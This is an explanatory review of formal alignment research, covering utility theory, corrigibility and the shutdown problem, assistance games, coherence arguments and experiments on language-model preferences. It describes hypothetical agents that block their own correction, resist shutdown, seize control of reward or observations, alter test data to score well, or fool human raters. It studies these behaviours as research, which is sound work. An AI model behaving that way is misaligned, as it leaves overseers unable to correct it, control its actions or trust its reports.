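# Formal frameworks for specifying and aligning the values of advanced AI agents

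## What does it mean to specify an AI agent's values formally?

Specifying an AI agent's values formally means stating what matters, and how much, precisely enough that the agent's best course of action follows by calculation. This work belongs to the mathematical part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Researchers describe an idealised agent, define what it would mean for that agent to have good values, learn them from people or accept correction, and then try to prove which designs meet the definition. They borrow most of their tools from economics, theoretical computer science and decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty.

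### Agents, policies and utility

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defines an agent in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* as anything that perceives and acts, which includes thermostats, robots, corporations and people. Formal work usually models the agent as interacting with its environment in a series of time steps. At each step, the environment is in some state, and the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed so far.

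An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so in effect it chooses between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) takes the outcomes to be whole sequences of states and actions, and the probabilities to be the agent's own beliefs. The relation "at least as good as" is then enough to define the agent's other preference relations. If the agent finds lottery X at least as good as Y, but not the reverse, it strictly prefers X. If it finds each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent. If it finds neither at least as good as the other, it has a gap in its preferences. Thornley requires only that the agent act as if it had beliefs and preferences, so these definitions don't presuppose an inner life.

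A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action for which this sum is largest. Only the relative spacing of the utilities matters, so multiplying them all by the same positive factor or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the agent's choices. Whether a highly capable agent must maximise expected utility, and which axioms would require it, is a separate and disputed question.

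*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives a small example of choosing a policy. An agent is helping someone delete files from a computer that is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only the owner knows which. Another program supplies the deletion code, which is equally likely to be legacy code, compatible only with version 1.0, or modern code, compatible only with version 2.0. The agent can see which kind it has. Running legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Running modern code is worth 5 on version 2.0, which is faster, and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. If no code runs, the result is 0.

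The agent may run the code, ask the owner first, or do nothing. Assume that the owner, who cannot see the code, says yes when the computer runs version 2.0 and no otherwise. The expected utilities are then:

| Code the agent sees | Run it | Ask the owner | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Modern | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Running legacy code, for instance, gives ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1. With three actions for each of two observations, there are nine policies. The best policy is to run legacy code immediately and ask about modern code. This policy is worth 1.75 on average.

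Reward is a different quantity, although people often confuse the two. A reward function gives the agent a number at each step, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the total, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Rewards commonly depend on what the agent observes. If the file-deleting agent earned reward whenever the files vanished from a directory listing, tampering with the listing would earn as much reward as deleting the files. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue more generally that the agents that score best on a reward defined over observations are likely to be those that seize control of their observations.

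### Three separate tasks

The designer who chose the numbers in the file example could have got them wrong. Suppose the crash also wipes the disk, and the designer scored only whether the files were gone. Running modern code on version 1.0 then gets a utility of 3 when it should get −5. This raises the expected utility of running modern code without asking from 0 to 4, which beats the 2.5 for asking, so the agent stops asking. Its calculation is correct, but the designer failed at the first task, stating the right goal.

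Getting a system to have the stated goal is a second task. Developers produce modern AI systems by deep learning, which Thornley summarises as automated trial and error on an enormous scale, rather than by typing in a utility function, and they have little idea what goes on inside the result. An agent trained only on version 2.0 machines might well learn to run modern code everywhere, even if every score it received was correct. Understanding what its designers meant would not be enough to give a system their goal either. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares the case with human beings and natural selection. People who learn that sex evolved for reproduction do not feel bound to serve that purpose or conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

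The third task is to keep the system correctable if either of the others fails. This is hard because a maximiser is not, by default, neutral about correction. Suppose the owner of the agent with the mistaken score for crashes plans to restore the −5. After the repair, the agent will ask about modern code instead of running it. By the agent's present, mistaken numbers, asking is worth 2.5 and running the code is worth 4, so the repair loses 1.5 each time modern code turns up. An agent that can foresee and block the repair therefore has a reason to block it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes this argument for utility functions in general, and adds that it holds even when the agent knows its programmers intended a different goal. The paper calls a system corrigible if, despite such incentives, it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention.

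Correction would be useful even if designers carried out the first two tasks flawlessly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three reasons a system might need it: the goal is mistaken, as when a system trained to win users' approval turns out to flatter them; the goal is correct, but the system generalises it wrongly in new situations; or the developers change what they want. An AI working exactly as intended could cause the third, for example by helping moral philosophers make progress.

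### Why a few rules or a single target looked inadequate

This worry predates the field. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. Russell quotes the warning in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). An obvious response is to choose a simple, plainly good purpose.

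Soares discusses two proposals of this kind. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent system that maximises the happiness the first system recognises. Soares replies that the most efficient way to do this would be to manufacture vast numbers of tiny animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. Hibbard later accepted the objection. In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent rewarded for finding new ways to compress its observations would be curious and creative. Soares argues that such an agent could earn more reward by building devices that show it long streams of encrypted data and then reveal the key.

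Both replies rest on the fact that maximising a goal that mentions only some of the variables people care about will often push the others to extremes. Hibbard's goal concerns the number of happy-looking things, but not their size or moral worth. In all human experience the happy-looking things were people, so nobody thought to specify that they should be. Soares calls this the problem of unforeseen maximums. Designers check a goal against the outcomes they can imagine, but a powerful search may settle on one they did not imagine.

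Rules work little better in this analysis, because each prohibition blocks only one way of reaching the target. If we forbid the dolls and then forbid drugging people, the system finds the next easiest way. A blanket rule such as "cure cancer without doing anything bad" covers every case only because human readers already know what "bad" includes. Some rules may also be unnecessary. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell considers Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells a robot to protect its own existence, unnecessary because a robot with any task already has a reason to keep functioning until the task is done.

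Much of the evidence for this consists of thought experiments about systems far more capable than any that existed when they were written. The real cases are modest. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002 that an evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillator circuit, had turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The search had exploited a feature of the world that its designers had not accounted for. Russell offers social media as a second case, arguing that algorithms that maximise clicks will learn to make their users more predictable. He supports the claim with a magazine article, and says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. These cases are a convincing argument against trusting a simple target under strong optimisation, but they do not show how detailed a specification would have to be before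 it was safe.

### What each programme set out to prove

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, set out its agenda in a 2014 report by Soares and Fallenstein. The report sorts the work into three categories that correspond closely to the three tasks. "Highly reliable agent designs" concerns agents that dependably pursue whatever goal they have. "Value specification" concerns what the goal should be and how a system could learn it. "Error tolerance" concerns agents that help their programmers fix mistakes. Most of the questions that Soares and Fallenstein considered ready for work fell under reliability: how an agent should model a world that it is part of, what makes a decision good, how to reason about what follows from known facts without the computing power to work it out, and how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

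MIRI wanted what it called a formal understanding, which its report explains using chess. No computer can search the whole tree of possible games, but the idealised procedure Claude Shannon described in 1950, which searches the tree and backtracks, defines what a practical shortcut should approximate. Before that idea was available, even a careful thinker could go badly wrong. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. A proof in MIRI's programme would therefore concern an ideal, establishing exactly what problem an aligned agent has to solve and what would count as solving it. Showing that a particular machine comes close enough is a further step, which MIRI thought would have to wait until someone had designs for such machines. MIRI conceded that in engineering, practice often comes before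 theory, but argued for putting theory first because the stakes were so high.

Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective at all, a practice so widespread in AI that he calls it the standard model. He proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The mathematical form is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one payoff function that only the human knows. The robot's uncertainty matters only because evidence can reduce it. If the robot could never learn more, it would lose nothing by averaging over the possible objectives and treating the average as a fixed objective, as in the standard model.

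A proof here is a conditional guarantee. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* describes the aim as a formal problem such that any machine that solves it is bound to benefit us. Russell reports two such results. The first is that, under certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs, a robot that solves an assistance game is never worse for the human than no robot. The second is that a robot uncertain about what the human wants has no incentive to stop the human from switching it off. If results like these held widely enough, the same mathematics would serve two of the tasks, because a machine still learning the goal would accept correction. This is appealing but risky, since an error in how the robot learns would then damage both.

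Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, within which one could prove that a given design is aligned. Its model is cryptography, where a security proof shows that nobody can break a protocol if certain assumptions hold, but doesn't protect a user who chooses an easily guessed password. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) likewise claims only that alignment proofs reduce the question of whether a design is safe to whether certain assumptions hold, which is easier to examine than a chain of informal steps, any of which may hide an assumption. In Kosoy's view, experiments alone are not enough, because without a theory nobody knows how far their results carry over to new systems and larger scales.

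Many of the theorems researchers hope to prove in this programme are bounds on regret, the gap between what an agent achieves and what it would have achieved if it had known its environment from the start. In the file example, an agent that knew the version would run code only when it was compatible, and would average 2. The best policy without that knowledge averages 1.75, so its regret is 0.25. If the agent kept working on the same computer, it would learn the version from the owner's first answer, and its regret would stop growing. Such a bound is an alignment guarantee if its utility is the one people want the agent to pursue. But these bounds fail where mistakes are permanent. Suppose action A leads irreversibly to a good state in one possible world and a bad state in another, while action B does the opposite. An agent that starts without knowing which world it is in can't guarantee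 low regret in both, and the agenda lists this among its main unsolved problems.

Decision theorists have mostly worked on a narrower question, the shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues posed it in 2015 as a simplified model of corrigibility, not as a proposal to fit real machines with buttons. They wanted a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a button, gives it no incentive to prevent or cause the pressing, makes it build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise leaves it pursuing its ordinary goal. Thornley reduces the problem to three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third requirement rules out an inert agent, which would satisfy the other two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and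 Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps these three requirements and treats the problem as a special case of the assistance game, connecting it to Russell's programme.

Thornley calls the method constructive decision theory. It asks how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way, whereas other decision theorists ask how agents do behave or how rational agents would. Thornley (2025) describes it as borrowing "from philosophy and economics to do AI engineering". He expects a solution to have three components: conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that any agent meeting them will let people shut it down, and a training method that produces such agents. The proof does not show that the training method works. Impossibility theorems are also useful. If every agent that satisfies a certain set of conditions will interfere with its shutdown button,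 then a safe agent must violate at least one of those conditions, and researchers can look for one that a useful agent could do without.

Researchers still disagree even about how to state the shutdown problem. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown. He sees no reason to assume that an agent should refrain from encouraging people to turn it off if its actions were about to lead to catastrophe. He also doubts that the existing theorems support the alarming conclusions often drawn from them.

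## Must a highly capable agent have a utility function?

Researchers in most of these programmes assume an agent that maximises expected utility. The usual defence of the assumption starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s about preferences over lotteries. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where p lies strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem has four axioms:

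- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, whatever Z and p are.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it strictly prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and strictly prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

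Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

An example with three outcomes shows where utilities come from. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and we assign A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee exactly one probability of A at which the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble between A and C. If that probability is 0.7, B has a utility of 0.7. Because B is as good to the agent as a 70% chance of A and otherwise C, a coin flip between B and C is as good as a 35% chance of A and otherwise C. The coin flip therefore has a utility of 0.35, and the agent would prefer a 40% chance of A and otherwise C. The utilities of A, B and C determine the agent's preference between any two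 of the infinitely many lotteries over them.

Nothing in the theorem explains why an agent would satisfy the axioms, or what would go wrong for one that didn't.

### Money pumps

Philosophers and economists have tried to supply the missing reason with money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. It starts with A and pays $1 to exchange it for C, another $1 to exchange C for B, and another $1 to exchange B for A. It now has A again but has lost $3, and the same trades can be repeated.

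This version works against an agent that doesn't look ahead. If the agent knew all three offers in advance, and knew that a refusal would end the sequence, it would see that trading C for B leads back to A. Because it prefers C to A, it would keep C, having paid 1 for something it wanted. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives more careful money-pump arguments for all four axioms, designed for agents that know every offer in advance.

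Completeness, which rules out gaps in an agent's preferences, is a harder case. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley, writing as EJT, explains that slightly improving one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Having to pick one doesn't make the two equal, because the pick can be arbitrary.

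The agent prefers the egg with the dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but cannot rank the album (B) against either. If it starts with A+, it might trade A+ for B and then B for A, losing the dollar for nothing. But its preferences don't require either trade, and it can avoid the loss by never taking an option worse than one it has turned down. After trading A+ for B, it would then refuse A and keep B. Refusing A doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A to B.

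The same rule would keep the agent with cyclic preferences from losing money only by making it act against one of those preferences. Once that agent has given up A for C, the rule forbids it to take B, which is worse than A, even though it prefers B to C.

Thornley argues that an agent with gaps never faces this conflict, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers it will get, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it has turned down G, and the rule now forbids Y because Y is worse than G. If the only other option, Z, is worse than Y, then both remaining options are worse than G, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned G down. The rule does make the agent's choices depend on its past, since an agent that starts with B may accept A if it has never held A+. Some researchers want to use such gaps to design agents that accept shutdown.

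Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so an agent that can safely have incomplete preferences may escape those arguments as well as the one for completeness.

### From coherence to goals

Gustafsson argues that the axioms are requirements of rationality. Writers on AI safety use a corresponding argument to predict how machines will behave. In Thornley's reconstruction, the first premise is that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless some utility function represents its preferences. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off than an available alternative in some respect it cares about, and better off in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies. It follows that such AI will behave as an expected utility maximiser. Writers typically add that such an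 agent will probably pursue goals, gather power and resources to achieve them, and resist people who try to shut it down.

Thornley rejects the opening premise and finds that none of the theorems people cite for it proves it. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in Leonard Savage's similar theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments do show that an agent will accept bets that are certain to lose if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances, but the proof assumes complete and transitive preferences.

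One reply is that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. On a looser definition, the term covers any result showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeat has a certain kind of consistency, and there are several such results. This is a fair point about the term, but it isn't an argument for completeness.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objects to a later step. Even if advanced AI does maximise expected utility, Shah argues, nothing follows about its goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Take any policy, and let h be a history of everything the agent has observed and done so far. Define

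U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy collects 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function like this, and it has no use for power or resources.

Shah's claim that every agent maximises some utility function and Thornley's claim that a capable agent might not maximise any seem to conflict because they count different things as outcomes. If outcomes are final possessions, such as the egg and the album, no utility function can represent the preferences of an agent with gaps. If outcomes are whole histories of offers and refusals, we can always construct a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour. But then the agent that paid 3 to end up with what it started with has made no mistake either, because it may have valued the sequence of trades itself. We therefore have to settle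 what an agent cares about before we can use a money pump to show that it has made an error.

So the argument needs a separate reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes in the world. Training may provide one, because developers usually score systems on results. A system that wastes effort going in circles scores worse, so training tends to remove that kind of inconsistency. People also want AI that gets things done. Shah accepts that goal-directed AI is likely for reasons like these. The objection is that these reasons come from how people build AI, not from a theorem, and designers might be able to build something else.

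Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence still pushes AI towards consistently acting to make certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah's construction doesn't refute this, because a push towards such behaviour is a weaker claim than an entailment. Coherence would give a twitching robot no reason to change, but it would give one to a system that already cares about some outcomes and can tell when its own choices needlessly give them up.

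Kosoy thinks disputes about single axioms miss the point. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats the theorems as evidence because a few natural assumptions lead to one narrow mathematical object. This should raise our confidence that the object is useful, and it isn't clear what a watertight proof would look like. Kosoy finds stronger support in the body of theory built on expected utility, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory. On this view, a productive critic would offer a better alternative or show that some very concrete problem cannot be solved without one.

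Kosoy accepts some useful departures from the standard model. In quantilization, an agent picks at random from the best fraction of its options instead of taking the very best. In Nash bargaining, it maximises the product of several expected utilities. Both came out of work on concrete problems, and Kosoy maintains that both can still be recast in von Neumann–Morgenstern form. This is a good defence of expected utility as a tool for studying agents that have goals, but much weaker evidence about what training will produce, since game theory would be just as fruitful if no language model ever had complete preferences. The shutdown problem may also be the kind of concrete problem that Kosoy asks critics to find.

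### Convergent rationality

The prediction could hold without the theorems if greater capability tended to make systems more agent-like. The machine learning researcher David Krueger calls this the convergent rationality thesis: as AI systems become more capable, they choose actions more for their consequences. Krueger distinguishes it from the claim that people will build goal-directed AI on purpose, which he considers the larger source of risk. The thesis matters most for systems whose designers tried to avoid such behaviour. If it is true, a safety plan that relies on keeping a system short-sighted, or ignorant of part of the world, may fail as the system improves.

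Krueger's example is a classifier trained to label data accurately. Real data is noisy, so even the best possible predictions will sometimes be wrong. If the classifier could alter the test data so that every example belonged to the same class, it could score 100%. A system that chose its actions for their effect on accuracy would do that. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning algorithms don't, even when they can. Under a strong form of the thesis, they would start to if given enough capacity and training pressure.

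For a sufficiently complex task, the simplest solution that training can find may be an internal process that plans, even if nobody asked for one. Systems can also use their surroundings to get around limits. OpenAI researchers trained simulated robots whose controllers had no internal memory, and came to believe that some of the robots were storing information in the position of their arms.

On the other hand, rationality often looks like a design choice. Developers can make an agent that considers only the next step, or give it a fixed and faulty model of its environment. Chess programs became far stronger than any human player without trying to take over the rest of the computer. Krueger suspects that the truth lies somewhere between the two views. An imperfectly rational agent may keep improving itself without ever crossing certain boundaries, just as repeatedly adding 1 to a finite number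 never produces an infinite one.

A useful test would hold the training objective fixed while capability rises. For example, developers could train a series of increasingly capable systems to care only about their next answer. It would count in favour of the thesis if the stronger systems began to give answers designed to influence later questions, and against it if they still cared only about their next answer while improving at everything else. Long-term planning by a system trained to complete long tasks is weak evidence either way, because the training already explains it.

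### Measured preferences in language models

Experimenters have mostly tested the narrower question of whether a language model's choices fit a utility function, and whether they fit better as models improve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

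They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean for x is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers held back, the closer the model's preferences come to a single scale.

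The fit improved steadily with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of them. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense.

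The results depend heavily on whether the model is forced to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o and also found a hierarchy when the model had to express a preference. When the model could give a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues took greater decisiveness as a sign that preferences were becoming more complete, but as the egg and the album show, a forced choice can't reveal whether the model has a preference or a gap in its preferences. Answering "depends" doesn't prove there is a gap either, since it is also a sensible answer to a vague question.

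Averaging a model's choices across different conditions can also make its preferences look more consistent than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of comparisons for each model. The sets differed in the severity of the violations and the order of the options. The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but in only 8 when each choice had to have a probability of at least 90%. Reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 cases. Yet after averaging over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets.

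A model might reasonably rank principles differently when the violations are more severe, but the order of the options should not affect its ranking. The result from Wasson and colleagues is a serious problem for any study that averages over order before testing for consistency, as *Utility Engineering* did. It may not hold for models that reason before answering, because they switched reasoning off and read each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word.

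Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model's inconsistent choices may come from switching between several consistent rankings rather than from error. They tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. A single ranking with random noise could not explain the pattern of choices, even when the wording and order were held fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

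Wasson and colleagues also found that only 13 of their 60 sets were consistent with a mixture of rankings. The two findings are compatible if a mixture is a better approximation than a single ranking but still not exactly right. The inconsistency extended to city populations, which have a correct order, so some of what looks like a conflict of values may be a more general unreliability in making comparisons.

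There is also evidence against the claim that coherence grows with capability. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an option should never make the model choose it less often. When models compared two versions of a statement directly, they preferred the more desirable one 97.3% of the time. But against the 30 other statements, only 59.5% of the curves showing how often models chose each version rose or stayed level across all seven. The table shows the models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

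| Model | Curves without a dip, reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped in five of the six cases. Size did not help consistently, since the middle GPT-5.4 model beat the largest in both columns. The measure counts one small dip among seven points as a failure, although most curves followed a clear trend overall. It also counts a flat curve as a success. Opus 4.6, which wrote the ladders and scored highest, had notably flat curves on average. A flat curve could mean that the outside statement was far better or far worse than the whole ladder, but a gap in the agent's preferences would also produce one, so a high score is not evidence that the agent's preferences are complete.

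A utility function that accurately predicts a model's choices may still have little to do with what the model tries to achieve. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who could not see the promise compared entries written for outcomes the model ranked high with entries written for outcomes it ranked low. The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance.

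The models could do better, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to make an effort. They also gave some weight to consequences, because their work got worse when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful. But each model's own measured ranking made no detectable difference. A one-line promise of sponsorship may be too weak an incentive to settle the question, and a stronger test would use agents whose actions bring about the outcomes they rank.

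## How could an agent learn what people want, and would it then defer to them?

A designer who can't write down the right utility function could instead build an agent that works it out from evidence. Daniel Dewey gave this idea a precise form in a 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*. Dewey's agent has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for how probable each one is, given everything the agent has observed and done. It values a possible future history h at

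V(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h), summed over the candidate utility functions U,

and takes the action with the highest expected V.

This formula uses the weights the agent will have at the end of the history, after learning from it, so information is valuable to the agent. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its user wants tea and a 40% chance that the user wants coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Asking subtracts 0.1 and always gets a truthful answer. Making tea at once is worth 0.6, while asking first is worth 0.9. An agent that scored every future with its current weights would not ask. By those weights it should make tea whatever the answer, so asking would only reduce the value from 0.6 to 0.5.

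Soares warns that a learner of that second kind could have the usual reason to block correction. If it rates a world full of smiling mechanical dolls highly, and predicts that more training data would lower that rating, its highest-rated action may be to remove its own ability to learn. Dewey's agent has no such motive, because it already takes into account what it would learn later.

A reward maximiser, by contrast, can do well by seizing control of its reward. If the user rewarded it by pressing a button after getting the right drink, it could press the button itself instead of making drinks. Dewey's agent gains nothing from pressing the button if its candidate utility functions concern only drinks. But its behaviour depends on the rule that connects evidence to utility functions. If the rule treated any message reading "tea, please" as evidence that the user wants tea, no matter who wrote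 it, an agent that found tea easier to make could write the message itself. Under Dewey's definition, the designer must supply both the rule and the candidate utility functions.

An agent could learn what people want from outcomes they have labelled as good or bad. Soares points out that people may leave out examples that seem too obvious to mention, such as dolls that imitate happiness, labelled as bad. A safe learner would have to notice which features its data barely cover and ask about them, starting with the most important. Soares imagines a system that spends one week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks whether brains matter only long after its programmers have lost interest.

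### Inferring goals from behaviour

Behaviour is a more plentiful source of evidence than labels. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual procedure, starting from behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. People make mistakes, so the usual model assumes a noisily rational person, who chooses better actions more often but not always. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write the probability that someone with goal θ takes action a as

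P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, θ)),

where Q(a, θ) is how well that person can expect to do after taking the action, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the person almost always picks the best action. After seeing the action, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ).

Suppose an agent thinks a user is equally likely to want tea or coffee, then sees the user walk to the kettle instead of the coffee grinder. If going to the right appliance is worth 1 more to the user than going to the wrong one, then with β = 1 the agent becomes 73% confident that the user wants tea, and with β = 3 it becomes 95% confident. Its confidence therefore depends on β, which represents how rational it assumes the user to be. Whether behaviour can determine values at all when people aren't fully rational is a separate and harder problem.

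Classical inverse reinforcement learning also treats the person as an expert working alone while the agent watches. In practice the agent will act too, and the person may choose actions partly to show it what to do.

### Assistance games

An assistance game puts both of them in the same model. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to Alan Fern and colleagues, who called such games hidden-goal Markov decision processes in 2014, and to Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a goal θ, which only the human sees. At each step both players act, both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and the state changes. The best pair of policies maximises

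J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)], summed over the time steps t.

In an assistance game, the assistant's score depends on the person's actual goal, not on whether the person approves of what it did. This is the main difference from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce responses that people rate highly and can end up rewarding it for fooling its raters. In an assistance game, deceiving the person earns nothing unless it serves the goal, and asking a question that clarifies the goal can raise the score by more than asking lowers it.

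Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a small example of what an assistant loses if it assumes the person is acting as they would alone. A person and a robot assistant are building one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are in place, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Someone working alone on A has to place a block at the side, while someone working alone on B could start with either block. A block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of A. If the robot's initial belief in A was b, its new belief is 2b/(1 + b), and the robot can't raise this by assuming that the person is more rational. At b = 0.2, the new belief is one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top instead, the robot concludes that the goal is B and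 completes it. A person who wants A therefore can't get it whenever b is below one third.

As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the person expects it to read each move as a signal. Someone who wanted B would then start by placing a block on top, because only B requires one there, so someone who starts at the side must want A. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of A whatever its starting belief. They prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

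Earlier researchers had worried that such robots depend too much on whether people mean to signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the outcome. This is true in the example, since the person can now get either shape. But someone who wants B and starts at the side without meaning to signal will get A.

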